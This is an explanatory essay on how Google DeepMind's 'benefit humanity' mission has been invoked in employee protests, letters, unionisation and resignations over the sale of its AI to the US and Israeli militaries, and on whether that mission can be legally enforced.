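The lab kept the phrase "benefit humanity" from its earlier mission. Google sells the lab's models through its cloud business, whose customers include armed forces. Since 2024, groups of the lab's employees have used the phrase to argue that these sales contradict the mission. Google first responded that the disputed contract had nothing to do with weapons or intelligence, but two years later it said it was proud to support national security.

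### The condition of 2014

When Google bought DeepMind, the founders obtained a promise about military use. According to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis has said that under the sale agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That wording is broad enough to rule out even an army's use of the technology to run its payroll. TIME describes the promise slightly differently, as covering military and surveillance uses. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long the promise was meant to last or what would happen if Google broke it.

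The founders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology. The board met only once, TIME reported, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles. Google issued the principles in 2018, after about 4,000 employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company had backed out of the work. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That year, DeepMind and several of its leaders also publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

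The AI Principles were looser than the 2014 condition. They let Google sell AI to an army as long as the product wasn't mainly a weapon, and accept a risk of harm if it concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Google then included DeepMind's technology in its cloud products and sold them to governments and their armed forces. One employee told TIME in 2024 that DeepMind might have been unhappy about defence contracts in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

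### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 of the lab's staff, about 5 per cent, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking its leaders to end the military contracts. They wrote that any involvement with the military and weapons manufacturers "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles". Their immediate concern was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. TIME had reported the month before that Google was supplying the Israeli military directly. The signatories said the letter was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict.

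They didn't quote the mission statement in the passages TIME published. Both the old and new wordings contain "benefit humanity", so it hardly matters which one they meant.

The signatories wanted the leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, and to cut off any military user's access to DeepMind's technology. They also asked for a new body to prevent such use in future. Google replied that Nimbus was for ordinary work by Israeli ministries on its commercial cloud and not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory called this reply "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

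At a staff meeting in June, Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Four people told TIME that Google had met none of the demands by August.

Ibrahim's answer described what the lab would make, but the staff had asked about what customers would do with it. For a program that does one job, such as predicting the structure of a protein, there is little difference between the two. A general-purpose model like Gemini can summarise a hospital's records or a list of targets, whatever its designers intended. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company saw little of how governments used its systems. Google might therefore have no way to detect a use that its terms of service forbade.

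### The rewritten principles

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced the new version in a post. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that shared these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. They thus counted national security among the benefits that AI should bring.

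This argument is serious because invasions do enormous harm, and a technology that helps a democracy deter one could benefit people as surely as a new medicine. If other governments will develop military AI regardless, a refusal by Google might only leave democracies with worse tools. But the argument does not explain why Google had to drop both pledges. It could, for example, have worked on cyber defence or logistics while keeping a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

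Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, who was a research scientist at the lab, objected that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the weighing of benefits against risks, which Google kept. But Turner is plainly right that the principles changed, because Google dropped the explicit bans. Those bans were the part of the principles that an employee could have cited against a particular contract, and the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council can no longer apply them.

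Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, according to *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a ZNetwork article by a DeepMind employee and union member. The article also says that Google ignored the petition and had not consulted the lab's safety and responsibility team before making the change.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google was supplying the American military well before the agreement that caused the largest protest. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-powered platform for all defence personnel. By March 2026 Google was providing the Pentagon with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for unclassified work.

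Google next agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. A person who spoke to Bloomberg said Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, and a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google described it as an amendment to an existing contract.

The reported terms come mainly from The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeats that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Jerusalem Post quoted a sentence from the contract that gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", but warned that Reuters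 could not verify the report.

Accounts differ on whether the contract rules anything out. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that it bars the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. Turner maintains that the contract contains no binding restrictions. The full text, which would settle this, isn't public, but what has come out favours Turner, because a supplier that cannot veto a use has little power to enforce a limit on it. In Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson presents the need for human oversight as the company's view of how people should use AI, which is weaker than saying that the customer has agreed to it.

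More than 600 Google employees had already written to Pichai to ask him to refuse. They wrote that they "want to see AI benefit humanity" and not see it used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways". They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but added that their concern "extends beyond" these, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly. The employees demanded that Google reject all classified work, which they saw as the only way to guarantee that it would not become associated with such harms.

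This was a broader group than in 2024, with signatories from Google Cloud and other divisions as well as the lab. They may not have been quoting the lab's mission deliberately, since the phrase is common. They sent the letter to Pichai, the head of the parent company, whereas in 2024 the lab's staff had appealed to the lab's own leaders without success.

Google answered that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies providing AI "in support of national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google had said that its Nimbus work was not classified. It could not say that about the Pentagon deal, and instead defended the work as worthwhile.

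### The union and the resignations

In early May staff in London instead sought union recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with a union. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its DeepMind members who voted had backed the bid. CWU and a second union, Unite, would together represent about 1,000 people. It is unclear how many of them support the bid, because only CWU members could vote and the union gave no number. A spokesperson for the lab pointed out that there had been "no vote to unionize" among staff in general (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

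The union members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that staff were considering "research strikes", withholding work likely to improve products such as Gemini. One employee told the magazine that leaders had repeatedly described military use as administrative, but that even administrative help made killing "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

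The ZNetwork article quotes the mission in full (with "responsibility" for "responsibly") and says that many people joined the lab because they believed in it. It argues that military contracts "make a mockery of that slogan", although the writer's colleagues still do work that lives up to it, on extreme weather, energy grids, Alzheimer's disease and cancer. The article therefore objects to Google's customers, and judges them by the mission.

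The lab refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in British workplace disputes, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), published the next day. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson says the unions asked to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". The campaign had started over other issues.

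Turner left on 9 June. Before Google signed, he had written a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms, a counteroffer he thought the company could defend. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. Because Jeff Dean, then the lab's chief scientist, had signed the 2018 pledge, Turner also tried to persuade him to threaten to resign. Google didn't announce the agreement internally, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He wrote that afterwards he "just couldn't do any more work".

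In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, also resigned over military contracts. She had joined in 2023 and had worked on AI to route electricity more efficiently. In her farewell letter to colleagues, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she wrote of a "fantasy world" in which AI could decarbonise grids, protect ecosystems and "*benefit humanity*" (her italics). "But it's not this world", she wrote, and "not *this type*" of general-purpose AI. Earlier protesters had wanted Google to keep Gemini away from armies so that it could do good elsewhere. Liguori went further because she thought that racing to deploy such systems in present conditions would do more harm than good overall. In her view, ending the Pentagon contract would not be enough to fulfil the mission.

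The union still had no recognition at the start of December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a ballot of some 1,200 London staff was expected soon, and that employees said DeepMind was now arguing that they could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The company has a legal point, because Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. The union could therefore win its ballot and still have no right to negotiate over work for the Pentagon. Winning would give it more bargaining power, though, and Steinhorn reports that the lab worries about losing researchers who are hard to replace.

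### How to count a benefit

Both sides can appeal to "benefit humanity" because the phrase doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against harms. Hassabis and Manyika count the security of democracies as a benefit, while the protesters count the harm to people whom an army kills or watches. The phrase also leaves open whether AlphaFold's value to medicine could make up for a harmful military contract.

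The word "humanity" slightly favors the protesters. The Pentagon's job is to protect one country and its allies, so Google also has to show that people elsewhere benefit. The claim that democracies should lead in AI is meant to show this. It may be true in general, but it doesn't follow that every lawful use by a democracy is good for humanity. A government can obey its own laws and still do great harm to foreigners, who had no say in those laws.

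Google DeepMind says on its website that its mission involves acting "in service of society's needs and expectations". An elected government has a good claim to speak for its society, certainly a better one than a few hundred engineers. But the lab serves people in many countries, and it doesn't say on its website which society's expectations should prevail when they conflict.

Google's remaining test, whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, is also difficult to apply in practice because it requires knowing what the project is. When Google agrees to "any lawful government purpose", it has to judge the whole range of possible uses in advance. The Pentagon then decides what to do with the model, on networks whose contents are secret. Google can decide whether to sell, but under the reported terms it gives up most of its say over how the model is used.

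The staff who object can't speak for humanity either, and they may not speak for most of their colleagues. The 2024 signatories were a twentieth of the lab, and 600 people are a tiny part of a company with well over 100,000 employees. Some colleagues may have kept quiet out of caution. Liguori published a DeepMind employment contract with a clause that forbids researchers from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn says the lab now plans to amend it. Others presumably agree with Google or don't think about the question much.

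### Who can enforce the mission

No one outside Alphabet has an obvious way to enforce the mission in court. The directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited cite it in their section 172 statement, but they owe their duties under that section to the company itself. If they neglected those duties, the company's shareholders could normally sue on its behalf, which here means Alphabet. A British company can write a purpose other than its shareholders' benefit into its constitution, but a sentence in a strategic report doesn't change the constitution. Alphabet is an ordinary business corporation with no legal duty to carry out its subsidiary's mission.

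The lab's leaders once sought a firmer arrangement, with more autonomy from Google as well as the ethics board. TIME dates the failure of their bid for autonomy to 2021. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first hoped to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to focus on "creating real trust" and taking part in Google's decisions. Turner replied that this participation had not produced one binding concession in the Pentagon agreement. He acknowledged that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, though no outsider can check that. Since August 2026, when Hassabis gave up running the lab, the arrangement has also depended on his successor.

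OpenAI and Anthropic have given their stated purposes more legal weight. Both are public benefit corporations, a type of American company whose charter names a public purpose that the directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025. A non-profit foundation controls the business, whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, where it is registered, that its directors would consider only that purpose when making decisions about safety and security. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also gave the power to elect most of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

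These arrangements would have given Google's protesters little legal recourse. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes. They must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth at least $2 million if that is less. Employees and members of the public cannot sue on these grounds unless they own enough shares. Directors also have wide discretion over how to balance the company's purposes.

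Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the Pentagon's demands in 2026. Anthropic, which was already supplying the military, refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work and said it protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, according to Turner.

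Two companies with similar legal purposes made different choices. Anthropic's charter may have made it easier to refuse, because its directors could defend the loss of business as part of the company's purpose. But Google walked away from Project Maven in 2018 without any such charter, and it had the same legal freedom to refuse when it signed with the Pentagon in 2026.
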